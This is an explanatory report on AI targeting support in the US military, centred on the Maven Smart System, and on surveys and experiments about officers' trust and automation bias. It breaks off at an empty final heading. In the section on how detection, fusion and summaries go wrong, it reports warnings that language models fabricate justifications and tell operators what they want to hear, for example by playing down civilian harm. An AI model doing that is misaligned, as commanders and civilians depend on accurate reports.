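# Commanders' trust in AI assessments, and credit and blame for AI-informed military operations

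## What an AI assessment is and how it reaches a commander

Armed forces use AI decision-support systems to sort intelligence, find possible targets and propose courses of action. This software gives a human an assessment or a recommendation, which the human may accept or reject. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, can select and attack a target without a further human decision. An AI assessment, or finding, is one output of a decision-support system, for example that a certain building is a military headquarters.

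Suppose a system has marked such a building on a map, and a commander now has to approve, delay or reject a strike on it. The commander has never seen the building and has only a label, a few images, a proposed weapon and an estimate of how many civilians might die. Several people and pieces of software have already handled the label. Each added something, and after each handover some information was no longer visible.

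### From the sensor to the commander

Public knowledge of how an AI assessment reaches a commander comes more from company demonstrations, exercises and policy papers than from records of real strikes. An assessment starts with satellite pictures, drone video, radar returns, intercepted communications, and databases of previously identified sites. The Maven Smart System, the targeting and command software that the data company Palantir builds for the US military, drew on 179 separate sources at US Central Command in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). No staff could read all of this unaided. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images. Georgetown University's Center for Security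 and Emerging Technology (CSET) warns that sensor availability and enemy deception both skew the data. People who later use the data cannot see what the sensors missed, and a database entry may not show when anyone last checked it.

An AI computer-vision model trained on labeled pictures then searches the material for objects and puts a yellow box around each possible target on the user's screen. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned, gives the example of a missile, which the software identifies by how closely an object matches the things labeled "missile" in its training data. A headquarters is harder to identify because a camera can't show what people use a building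 for. The label has to come from the vehicles outside, the aerials on the roof, radio traffic or an old database entry. The analyst who opens the yellow box sees the label and the picture, but not which features produced the label or what the training pictures left out.

Analysts confirm or discard these labels, a step that CSIS calls quick and straightforward in Maven. A careful analyst adds what the model lacks, such as a second source, knowledge of the district or a reason for doubt. But the next office receives a confirmed target and may not receive the analyst's doubts. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical case in which software does more of the analyst's job. AI agents combine intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts from nearby civilians. They then present a ranked list of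 targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm. The list shows more of the evidence than a yellow box alone, but it also determines what the analyst looks at first, and sites ranked low may never be examined.

Targeting staff then review the intelligence behind the target and check whether striking it would be lawful (US doctrine calls these steps vetting and validation), rank it against other targets, choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. A judge advocate, a military lawyer serving with the command, advises on the law.

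Information was getting lost or mixed up at this stage long before AI. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how staffs that plan air campaigns build their target lists in Excel spreadsheets and PowerPoint slides. Different headquarters hold different versions, and a mix-up can kill civilians or friendly troops. A shared platform would remove that source of error, but the estimate of civilian harm would still depend on identifying the target correctly. If the staff mistake the building for a headquarters, they will expect few civilians inside, and the low estimate will then seem to support the strike.

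The commander receives the end product of the analysis. A person quoted in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a republished BBC report of October 2026, said officials often used Maven when compiling one-page briefs for the chain of command. A page is a sensible length for someone with many decisions to make. The ICRC is concerned about what goes into it, because when software merges many analytical steps into one output, the human can only approve or reject the result, and the only judgment left is whether to rely on the system.

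Delay is the option that lets the commander recheck the earlier steps, by asking for the original imagery, the date of the database entry, or another drone pass. But waiting carries risks. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's case, the target prepares to move and the only munition within reach has a larger blast radius, so the commander and the lawyer must weigh the target's escape against the added danger to civilians.

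### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to drone footage. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. "Maven" still refers to the whole program, including the detection models, while the Maven Smart System is the platform where users see and act on the detections. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment force, shaped the platform through an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon. Its first trial, in August 2020, did not go especially well. By 2022, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write, the system had become central to the corps's targeting.

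On a single map, a user can select a detected target, compare the available strike assets by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems. Palantir says humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report that Newsmax published as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

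Language models came later. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's AI model, onto classified networks, and Claude went on to supply Maven's language functions. Officers could then question the data in ordinary language, and Al-Monitor (2026) reports that this opened Maven to a far wider range of users. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief cited by CSIS, said a language model can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from the vision models and help analysts interpret what the enemy intends.

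The most repeated claim about Maven is that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people at XVIII Airborne Corps could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, August 2024) reported this comparison. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. The result comes from exercises and compares output with headcount, without giving a rate of wrong identifications for either cell. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco for a hundredfold cut in time, but Probasco compared numbers of staff.

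CSIS credits Maven with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. It says this was ten times what was possible before. That is about one target every 86 seconds, but many people worked in parallel and planners may have prepared targets well in advance, so the rate does not measure how long a commander spent on each target. CSIS also says the speed does not reduce rigor, but its figures cover only pace and manpower.

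Use of Maven was still growing in late 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 in September. At the same event, Stanley said that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. A Pentagon order of March 2026 called for Maven to become a program of record, with a lasting place in the budget, by the end of September. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the system now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. In November the Coast Guard included Maven in a modernization plan, according to *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

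Maven's language model has changed, and accounts differ on when. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic in February 2026, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But people familiar with the matter told the BBC in early October that the Pentagon had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and several described it as part of Maven. The Pentagon has since stopped using all Anthropic products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

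Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Neither remark is a measure of accuracy. After such a swap, the map and the yellow boxes can look the same, but a different model writes the summaries, and what an officer learned about the old model's mistakes may no longer apply.

### How detection, fusion and summaries go wrong

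The finding that a building is a headquarters may depend on object detection, data fusion and a language-model summary. A check that catches an error in one can miss an error in another.

Object detection identifies what is in a picture, and it tends to fail when the scene differs from the pictures it was trained on. Probasco writes that soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. Someone who knows the terrain will often catch this kind of mistake by looking at the image again, because they can see whether an object such as a truck is there.

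Data fusion combines detections with other reports and records about the same place. If the software matches a new image to an outdated record, the conclusion can be false even though the image is accurate. On the first day of the war, a US missile struck a school in Minab, Iran. The school had been inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). A record older than the wall would place the school on military ground, and studying the image more closely would not correct that record. Someone has to check the record's age and origin early because, as the ICRC notes, errors in machine-learning systems can cascade through all the functions that follow.

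CSET warns that language models may present incorrect information confidently, fabricate justifications, and make users more likely to accept a mistaken recommendation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that a model may tell operators what they want to hear, for example by playing down civilian harm. They cite experiments in which leading models behaved this way, but no military case. The danger is still plausible because such errors are hard to notice. An operator can see a box around the wrong object, but a summary that turns "possible headquarters" into "headquarters" reads as smoothly as a correct one, and the reader can find the change only by checking the underlying reports.

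### Trust, reliance and the two errors

Trust is people's reported expectation that a system will perform reliably. Reliance is what they actually do with its advice. Joe O'Callaghan, an AI director at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran much of Maven, said in remarks quoted by the outlet Hvylya that every commander uses the AI, and that those who push back turn out to have it on their screens. O'Callaghan led Maven's development at XVIII Airborne Corps and is not a neutral source, and having the AI on a screen is a weak form of reliance. Still, officers' stated opinions and their conduct need to be measured separately.

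Calibrated trust matches how often the system is right in the current conditions, so more trust is not always better. Some operators in Probasco's study disabled algorithms when they noticed a drop in accuracy, as a calibrated user would.

Automation bias means accepting automated advice that is wrong, which Kahn and colleagues call an error of commission, or failing to act because the system gave no alert, which they call an error of omission. A commander makes an error of commission by striking the marked building even though the drone feed shows children in the yard. A staff officer makes an error of omission by concluding that a hospital is not on protected ground because it has no blue outline, when the database lacked an entry for it.

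Real cases are harder to interpret. According to early reports, operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that generated targeting recommendations in Gaza, had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this account is probably wrong and write that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted. If they are right, the main issue was how much risk of error commanders chose to accept, which more vigilant operators would not have resolved.

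Algorithm aversion is the reverse tendency, in which people reject algorithmic advice even when they know it is the better guide. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it with their own mistaken judgment. The stress may explain the error as much as any distrust of the machine.

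### Blame, responsibility and liability

Blame, responsibility and liability are easy to confuse after a failed strike. Blame is the fault that people assign for an outcome, as credit is the praise, and they may blame someone who had little control. Responsibility is the duty to make a decision and answer for it. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas quotes a Pentagon official who placed responsibility with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The ICRC likewise insists that humans must make the legal judgments. Liability requires a breach of law, which for a commander can include failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, under the doctrine of command responsibility. A commander can therefore be responsible for a strike on the wrong building and take the blame for it, yet face no liability. Gary Corn, a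 former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that an investigation would try to establish whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system behind it.

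## What officers say makes them trust AI

Officers' trust in an AI assessment affects whether they rely on it, and researchers have mostly studied that trust by asking them about it. Officers and cadets in the United States, Finland and Australia say they want a human involved in military decisions and that their trust in AI depends on certain conditions. Nearly all of them were students on a course when they answered, and most of the questions were about hypothetical systems.

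### The war college experiment

The most detailed study is *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) by Paul Lushenko, an Army lieutenant colonel who teaches at the US Army War College. In October 2023, he surveyed officers there and at the Naval War College. Both colleges teach experienced officers, from whom the US military will choose its generals and admirals, and most respondents were between 36 and 55 years old. In an earlier account of the survey for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Lushenko reported nearly 100 usable responses and more than 800 ratings. He used a convenience sample of officers he could reach, not a random sample of the armed forces.

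The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which people judge descriptions made up of several features and a computer picks the value of each feature at random. An officer might read about a very precise ground system that runs without human control, kills few civilians and operates under no regulation, and then read a description in which all of those features are different. The researcher works out how much precision matters from the officers' ratings instead of asking them directly. Because the values are random, the precise systems have on average the same mix of other features as the imprecise ones, so a difference in their ratings can be attributed to precision. The method also makes it harder for officers to give the answer that sounds right.

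Each officer read nine descriptions of a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology against a peer adversary. The officer rated each description from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Feature | What varied | Average trust, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Ground, air or space | No clear effect |
| Purpose | Strikes, or non-lethal work such as intelligence collection | 0.68 for intelligence collection, lower for strikes |
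| Precision | Moderate, substantial or maximum | 0.59, 0.62 and 0.70 |
| Autonomy | Manual, mixed control or full autonomy | 0.68 for mixed control, 0.59 for full autonomy |
| Civilian casualties | From 0–2 upward | 0.47 at the highest level |
| Soldiers saved | From 0–2 upward | 0.58 at the lowest level |
| Contribution to the mission | Low, medium or high | 0.67 for high |
| Regulation | None, US or international | 0.66 for US, 0.67 for international |
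| Other countries using it | China, Russia, France, Turkey, Israel or Saudi Arabia | No clear effect |

Each average covers every description that had the feature, regardless of its other features. On this scale, 0.5 is the midpoint and 0.25 is one step on the original five-point scale, so an average of 0.70 corresponds to 3.8 out of 5, and 0.59 to about 3.4. An average of 0.70 does not mean that 70 percent of the officers trusted the system, or that it was right 70 percent of the time. Going from moderate to maximum precision raised trust by less than half a step. Most of that gain came between substantial and maximum precision, since the margins of error for moderate and substantial precision overlap.

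Civilian casualties affected trust far more than any other factor. Trust fell by 0.31, or about one and a quarter steps, between the lowest and highest casualty levels. One officer distrusted any system that would cause 1,000 to 2,000 civilian casualties to save two soldiers or fewer, but would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many US soldiers.

Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with mixed control, in which the machine does part of the work and a human keeps some control. Combining full autonomy with strikes lowered trust further. But officers also trusted manually operated AI less than AI under mixed control, so more human control didn't always increase trust.

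Intelligence collection scored 0.07 higher than strikes, roughly a quarter of a step. This comparison is the closest to an AI decision-support system, but it is hard to apply because the survey treats the two purposes as alternatives. When software marks a building as a headquarters, it is doing intelligence work that may lead directly to a strike. The survey's results don't establish which level of trust would apply to that finding.

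Most of the averages, including those for the features that made no difference (around 0.65), are on the trusting side of the midpoint. Lushenko reads the results as evidence that officers are skeptical of AI, and one officer did write, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." But "conditional" seems a better word for these officers.

### Trust when nobody states the accuracy

The officers were judging fictional systems whose precision was stated in the descriptions. Commanders in the field seldom know how precise a system is. The software may assign a confidence level to a target, but that is its own estimate and can be badly wrong. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, cites a US Air Force targeting algorithm whose success rate seemed to be 90 percent but turned out to be closer to 25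 percent. One of Lushenko's officers wanted more than 95 percent accuracy from any strike system that had no human to hold accountable. A commander could apply that rule only if someone had already measured the system's accuracy in similar conditions.

Officers also read in the descriptions how many civilians the system had harmed and how many soldiers it had saved before they said whether they trusted it. A real commander deciding on a strike has only an estimate of civilian harm, so the largest effect in the experiment comes from information that commanders get afterward. Some of the drop in trust may reflect officers' judgment of the result more than their expectations of how the system will perform.

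It is also unclear what kind of AI the officers had in mind. The 2026 article presents their answers as evidence about AI in strategic deliberations, while the earlier account for the Modern War Institute treats them as views on battlefield technology. The scenario mentioned only a new technology used by Army forces. Lushenko argues that attitudes carry over from one level of war to another because senior officers have to connect tactics with strategy. Lushenko suggests that anyone who doubts this could rerun the survey with a scenario about strategic decisions, which would be worth doing. Some of the random combinations in the scenario were also odd, such as a communications relay that causes civilian casualties.

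The conjoint survey also gave every officer the same calm setting, without the fatigue and anxiety of a crisis. Earlier research suggests that danger changes what people trust. In 2017 Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald reported that US personnel who coordinate air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops on the ground were under fire, though some drone operators disputed this finding. The survey is good evidence about which considerations officers weigh, but much weaker evidence about how far a commander would trust a particular assessment in a crisis.

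### Do international rules spread accountability?

International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation, about as much as keeping some human control did. Lushenko had predicted trust would be strongest under the broadest rules, and suggested that such rules might also help "diffuse accountability" for unintended harm, especially civilian casualties.

The suggestion that officers expected international rules to protect them is a conjecture. The survey recorded how much officers trusted each system under each kind of regulation, which cannot show whether they had that expectation. It also did not vary who would be held responsible for a failure.

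The results give little support to the idea that officers valued international rules because they spread accountability more widely. If that were the reason, those rules should have added something to US regulation, but the averages were 0.67 and 0.66, a difference that was not statistically significant. US rules might spread accountability too, so this does not rule the idea out. The officers' comments suggest a simpler motive. One wanted international oversight to make sure that systems comply with international law as well as US law. The officer who asked for 95 percent accuracy where no human could be held accountable seems to have wanted more accountability rather than a way to dilute it.

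Lushenko similarly suggests that congressional approval might shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong. Officers who favored congressional approval of military AI trusted it more, by 0.14, but the result passes only a loose test of statistical significance. Congressional approval was not one of the nine random features, so the finding is only a correlation between two opinions and could reflect a general confidence in institutions. To test the blame-shielding idea, a researcher would have to vary who had authorized a system and then ask officers who they expected would be blamed if it failed.

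### Support without trust

Officers can support a technology they don't trust. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes a separate experiment at the same two colleges, also in October 2023, which divided officers into five groups. Four groups read about AI used for tactical or strategic decisions, under human or machine oversight. The fifth group's scenario specified neither the type of decision nor the type of oversight. All the officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it.

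Officers' trust was lowest when AI was used for strategic decisions under machine oversight, at 18.8 percent below the fifth group. When humans oversaw the strategic use, trust was higher but still 10.5 percent below that group. This second case includes AI decision-support systems that help staffs forecast enemy actions or choose between strategies.

When AI made tactical decisions under machine oversight, with soldiers in effect working for the software, officers supported its use significantly more than they trusted it. In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, with Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko explains this by saying that senior officers have absorbed a message from the top of the military that AI is a game-changer and that the United States needs it to stay ahead. That is plausible, but the officers may also have decided for themselves that an imperfect system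 is better than none against a fast opponent. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, officers who say they distrust AI may still rely on it just as much.

The same study found more trust among officers who worried that other countries' adoption of AI would leave the United States behind. In the conjoint, which assigned the other country at random, it made no clear difference which country had the technology. These results may not conflict, because the first compares officers who already held different views, and those who think the United States must have AI may be inclined to trust it. Some officers in the conjoint wrote that adoption by adversaries made them less confident, and one explained that China might have developed countermeasures.

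### Cadets

In November 2023 Lushenko extended the conjoint survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains US students to become officers. According to the account for the Modern War Institute, the cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. Less accurate systems misidentify more targets, so the cadets were accepting a greater risk that a target identified as a headquarters would be something else.

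Age alone may not explain this, because cadets also have less experience than war college students. Few have had to live with the consequences of a targeting decision, and their views could change once they do. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (Lushenko and Sparrow, 2024) examines the common assumption that junior personnel will trust AI in future wars. In the podcast, Lushenko describes cadets as people who can be trained to trust AI, and who may be as much "digital immigrants" as digital natives.

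Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, warns in the same discussion against deferring to people who grew up with a technology, because familiarity can make them less critical of it. Adam Henschke, a philosopher at the University of Twente, adds that neither generation's attitude shows whether a system deserves trust. The cadets' higher ratings could be better or worse calibrated than the colonels'. Researchers would have to compare the ratings with a real system's performance to find out, but these systems were fictional.

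### Officers outside the United States

In Britain, Miron and colleagues (2025) studied senior officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College. Lushenko reports that these officers drew on a defined set of factors, largely the same ones as in the conjoint experiment, when they considered AI for tactical, operational and strategic decisions. He thinks this suggests that the American results may hold in other countries. The overlap suggests that British and American officers consider similar factors, but the two groups could still weigh them differently. For example, one might care more about regulation and less about soldiers saved.

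In *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen (2026) surveyed students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course between 2023 and 2025. The 134 who replied, 69 percent of those invited, came from all branches of the armed forces and the Border Guard. Officers at their level typically have ten to fifteen years of service. One statement in the survey was about whether they could rely directly on an AI-generated common operational picture, the shared map of friendly and enemy forces that a headquarters works from. A false label on that map can mislead everyone who uses it.

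Many officers said they could rely on AI if it had been tested enough, had proved reliable in practice and worked in a way they could understand. Some thought it would make fewer mistakes than a single person when combining large amounts of data. Many still wanted a human to interpret the results, and many said they would trust AI once the technology had matured.

Unlike these conditions, the nine features in Lushenko's conjoint experiment with American officers did not include whether officers could understand how the system worked. Turunen and Keinonen write that the US and Australian studies, like their own, link trust to understanding. (The Australian study surveyed defense academy cadets about autonomous weapons in 2019.) But the conjoint experiment cannot confirm that link for American officers, and in Lushenko's other experiment, those with more education trusted AI less. Understanding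 a system may well help an officer judge when to trust it, but it won't necessarily raise trust overall.

The Finnish survey also told officers to assume that the law allowed each use of AI and that other NATO members had approved something similar. This keeps legal doubts out of the answers, but it also means the survey can't show whether international rules affect Finnish officers' trust.

Opinion shifted during the study. In autumn 2025 most answers favored using AI as widely as possible, and officers argued that limiting it to routine data collection would give an advantage to the adversary, by which they meant Russia. Like the American officers who supported AI they distrusted, officers can support using a system out of necessity before anyone has shown that it is reliable.

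There are fewer interviews with serving commanders than surveys of officers in education. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025) drew on interviews with British defense practitioners, legal experts and people leading AI adoption. It lists technological limits and legal accountability among the difficulties of bringing AI into battlefield command. These concerns overlap with the survey answers, but they are obstacles to adoption and don't measure how much any commander trusts an assessment.

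In *Trust but Verify*, Perry (2026), a serving US officer, proposes that commanders judge a language model much as they would a junior lieutenant, by its character, competence and control. Character means that its answers fit military norms and values, competence means that it stays accurate in unfamiliar or hostile conditions, and control means that humans can override it, audit it and understand its output. Perry scores models using weighted results from an existing set of tests, and concludes that none is perfect but some suit military work better than others. The weights are Perry's own proposal, and Perry acknowledges that good measures of transparency and accountability are still missing. A commander can also watch how a lieutenant learns from a mistake, but may not get that chance with a model, because the armed forces may replace it with another, as happened with Maven.

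### Trust among operators, leaders and the public

Balis and O'Neill start from the premise that armed forces can use AI effectively in decisions only if operators, commanders, political leaders and the public all trust it. Public attitudes shape how policymakers see a use of AI, the armed forces must be willing to approve it, and individuals must be willing to work with it. A commander who trusts a targeting system may still lose it if a government won't defend its use or an ally in a joint operation finds it unacceptable.

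Balis and O'Neill divide trust into five "trust points": the purpose the AI is used for, the data that goes in, the way the system processes it, the output, and the organization around the system. These multiply, so if trust in any one is zero, overall trust is zero. Suppose a commander accepts the use of AI to find targets and trusts the software, but knows that the database used to label a target as a headquarters is years out of date. Trust in the software can't make up for the lack of trust in the data. The multiplication is a useful way to picture how trust can fail, but Balis and O'Neill did not fit it to data.

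They also explain why military trust is hard to calibrate. A financial firm can check an algorithm against the market every day, but armed forces fight rarely, and the effects of a decision may take a long time to appear, by which point many other things have influenced the outcome. Some outputs are also easier to check than others. A headquarters can confirm where its own units are, but not what the enemy intends. And commanders sometimes ask for new intelligence because they dislike the first report, so their trust in an output may depend on whether it matches what they already believed.

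People can also trust a system because they know and trust someone responsible for it. When the French Army introduced machines to pack parachutes, the parachute regiments lost confidence in the packing. The army then required the machine's supervisor to jump with a parachute picked at random from those the machine had packed, which helped restore confidence. Balis and O'Neill think early users of military AI have a similar reason for trust, since they often know the developers. This kind of trust will be harder to build as systems spread to people who have never met the developers. The developers of a targeting system also can't reassure users as the supervisor did, because they don't bear the physical risk of a wrong label.

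The paper bases its claims on earlier research and interviews with 22 named people from the armed forces, universities and industry. The interviewees included Major General Jim Morris, then commander of Britain's Standing Joint Force Headquarters, and the head of Palantir's British defense business. Balis worked for QinetiQ, a defense technology company. The interviews supply good examples, including the parachutes, but the paper does not compare trust across its four groups, and it draws on no survey of politicians or the public.

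It is still uncertain whether armed forces need officers' trust to adopt AI effectively. The officers Lushenko surveyed supported AI that they did not trust, and Lushenko notes that they may have no choice but to adopt it when political and military leaders tell them to. Armed forces can evidently adopt a system without everyone's trust. But Balis and O'Neill link trust to effective adoption, and an officer who uses a system only under orders may recheck every finding or quietly ignore it. To show that trust makes adoption more effective, researchers would need to compare how well units perform with systems they trust and with systems they don't, which opinion surveys do not measure.

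## How people act on AI advice in military experiments

Researchers run experiments to see how people act on AI advice, which surveys of officers' trust don't measure. They give participants a task, record a first answer, show them an AI recommendation and let them change their answer. Participants who then switch from a right answer to a wrong one show automation bias. Most participants have been cadets or civilian volunteers who decided alone, often within seconds.

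### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people from an earlier survey of the public in nine countries, choosing those who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

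All participants judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or enemy, using the wing's taper, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. They practiced on five pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then did ten more rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In the last five, which were harder, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

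In eight of the nine conditions, a "team member" offered an identification after each first answer. The instructions described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right or wrong. People could then keep their answer or switch. In the other condition, people received no advice and their first answer stood.

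Kahn and colleagues counted errors only in the five easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds in which the person switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Adjusted share of rounds in which the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

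The two sets of percentages have different denominators. The unadjusted rates cover all 516 and 1,592 rounds, including the half or so in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. The researchers based the adjusted rates on only the 870 rounds with wrong advice across both groups, and controlled for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and attitudes toward it. The margins of error are wide, at 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public, but they don't overlap.

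The adjusted rates are the better guide to how people respond to a bad recommendation. They still don't exactly measure how often people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, because in some of those rounds the person had already made the same mistake as the AI.

How often people accept errors in practice also depends on how often the system makes them. If a system were wrong in one finding out of ten and cadets behaved as they did here, they would give up a right answer in fewer than one finding in a hundred. But they might check such a system less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

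### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets better calibrated, though they say they cannot prove it. Cadets scored almost twice as high on knowledge of AI, but in the adjusted analysis, a person's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. This result fits poorly with the idea that learning about AI protected the cadets.

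The cadets were also much better at the task. They identified 77 percent of the practice pictures correctly, while the public identified 52 percent, barely better than guessing. The adjustment should remove some of this difference, but five practice pictures are a rough measure of skill. The public had also taken the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, when far fewer people had used a chatbot. The researchers argue that the gap doesn't matter because the aircraft task requires no knowledge of technology. This is a fair point about the task, but it is less convincing as a claim about how people react to an adviser labeled "AI".

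The Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the experiment's findings, because the experiment did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told the outlet that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now."

Stated trust doesn't explain the difference either. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cadets' average trust in AI was 0.61 and the public's was 0.59, and this score did not predict who would follow wrong advice. However, more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, while the public leaned toward agreeing.

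Cadets also responded to how the adviser was described. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing, while the public's rates were almost identical, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. (The paper's tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as its text, so the difference between cadets and the public is more dependable than the levels.) Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration. Preferring a tested system is sensible, but the two advisers in this experiment were wrong equally often, and a claim of extensive testing would presumably have influenced cadets even if the system were poor.

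### What the algorithm aversion figures count

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4 percent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 percent of the public's. They conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias, and that whatever protected cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice. These figures don't support either conclusion, because they appear to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer.

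According to the paper, the analysis covered cases where the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the totals are close to the expected number of all rounds with AI advice. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in all. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 of those rounds should have had it. The paper's total is 516. The same calculation for the public gives 1,560, and the paper's total is 1,592. Both totals would be much smaller if the researchers had removed the rounds in which the AI and the person agreed.

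The number of aversion cases supports the same conclusion. The AI's advice was correct in roughly 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, and the paper classes 229 of these as aversion. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets must have started with the wrong answer in almost nine out of ten of the 258 rounds, though they had got most of the practice pictures right. The count is probably this high because the paper treats advice as followed only when a cadet switches answers. A cadet who correctly answered "enemy", saw that the AI also said "enemy" and kept that answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

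Under this definition, a group that never changed an answer would score about 50 percent, because the advice was correct about half the time. Scores of 44.4 and 45.1 percent show that people seldom switched after correct advice, but they include rounds in which people had no reason to switch. To measure how often people turned down help they needed, the researchers would have to count only the rounds in which the first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Even then, as they acknowledge, someone might keep a wrong answer out of confidence in their own judgment, without distrusting the AI.

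The 20 and 143 cases of automation bias do not have this problem, because people can switch to wrong advice only if it differs from their first answer.

### A little knowledge of AI

The public sample came from a larger experiment with the same aircraft task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom to learn how people's knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI affect their use of its advice.

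Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least background switched after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The differences are modest, and few people were at the top of the scale. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

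Switching is also not the same as automation bias, because it includes correcting a mistake after good advice as well as abandoning a right answer after bad advice. A separate analysis gives better evidence on whether knowledge helps. Among people who had done poorly during practice, the share of switches that went from a wrong answer to a right one rose with background in AI, from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent.

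People's confidence in themselves also mattered. Those who got all five practice pictures wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got all five right. A commander who has never learned to read radar imagery may be in a similar position to the first group when given an AI assessment based on that imagery.

The effect of the label "AI" depended on how much the adviser had been tested. People followed the human analyst more often than the AI when the adviser was extensively tested, but followed the AI more often when it was still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may consider even a partly tested algorithm better than a partly trained person.

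### When the evidence has disappeared

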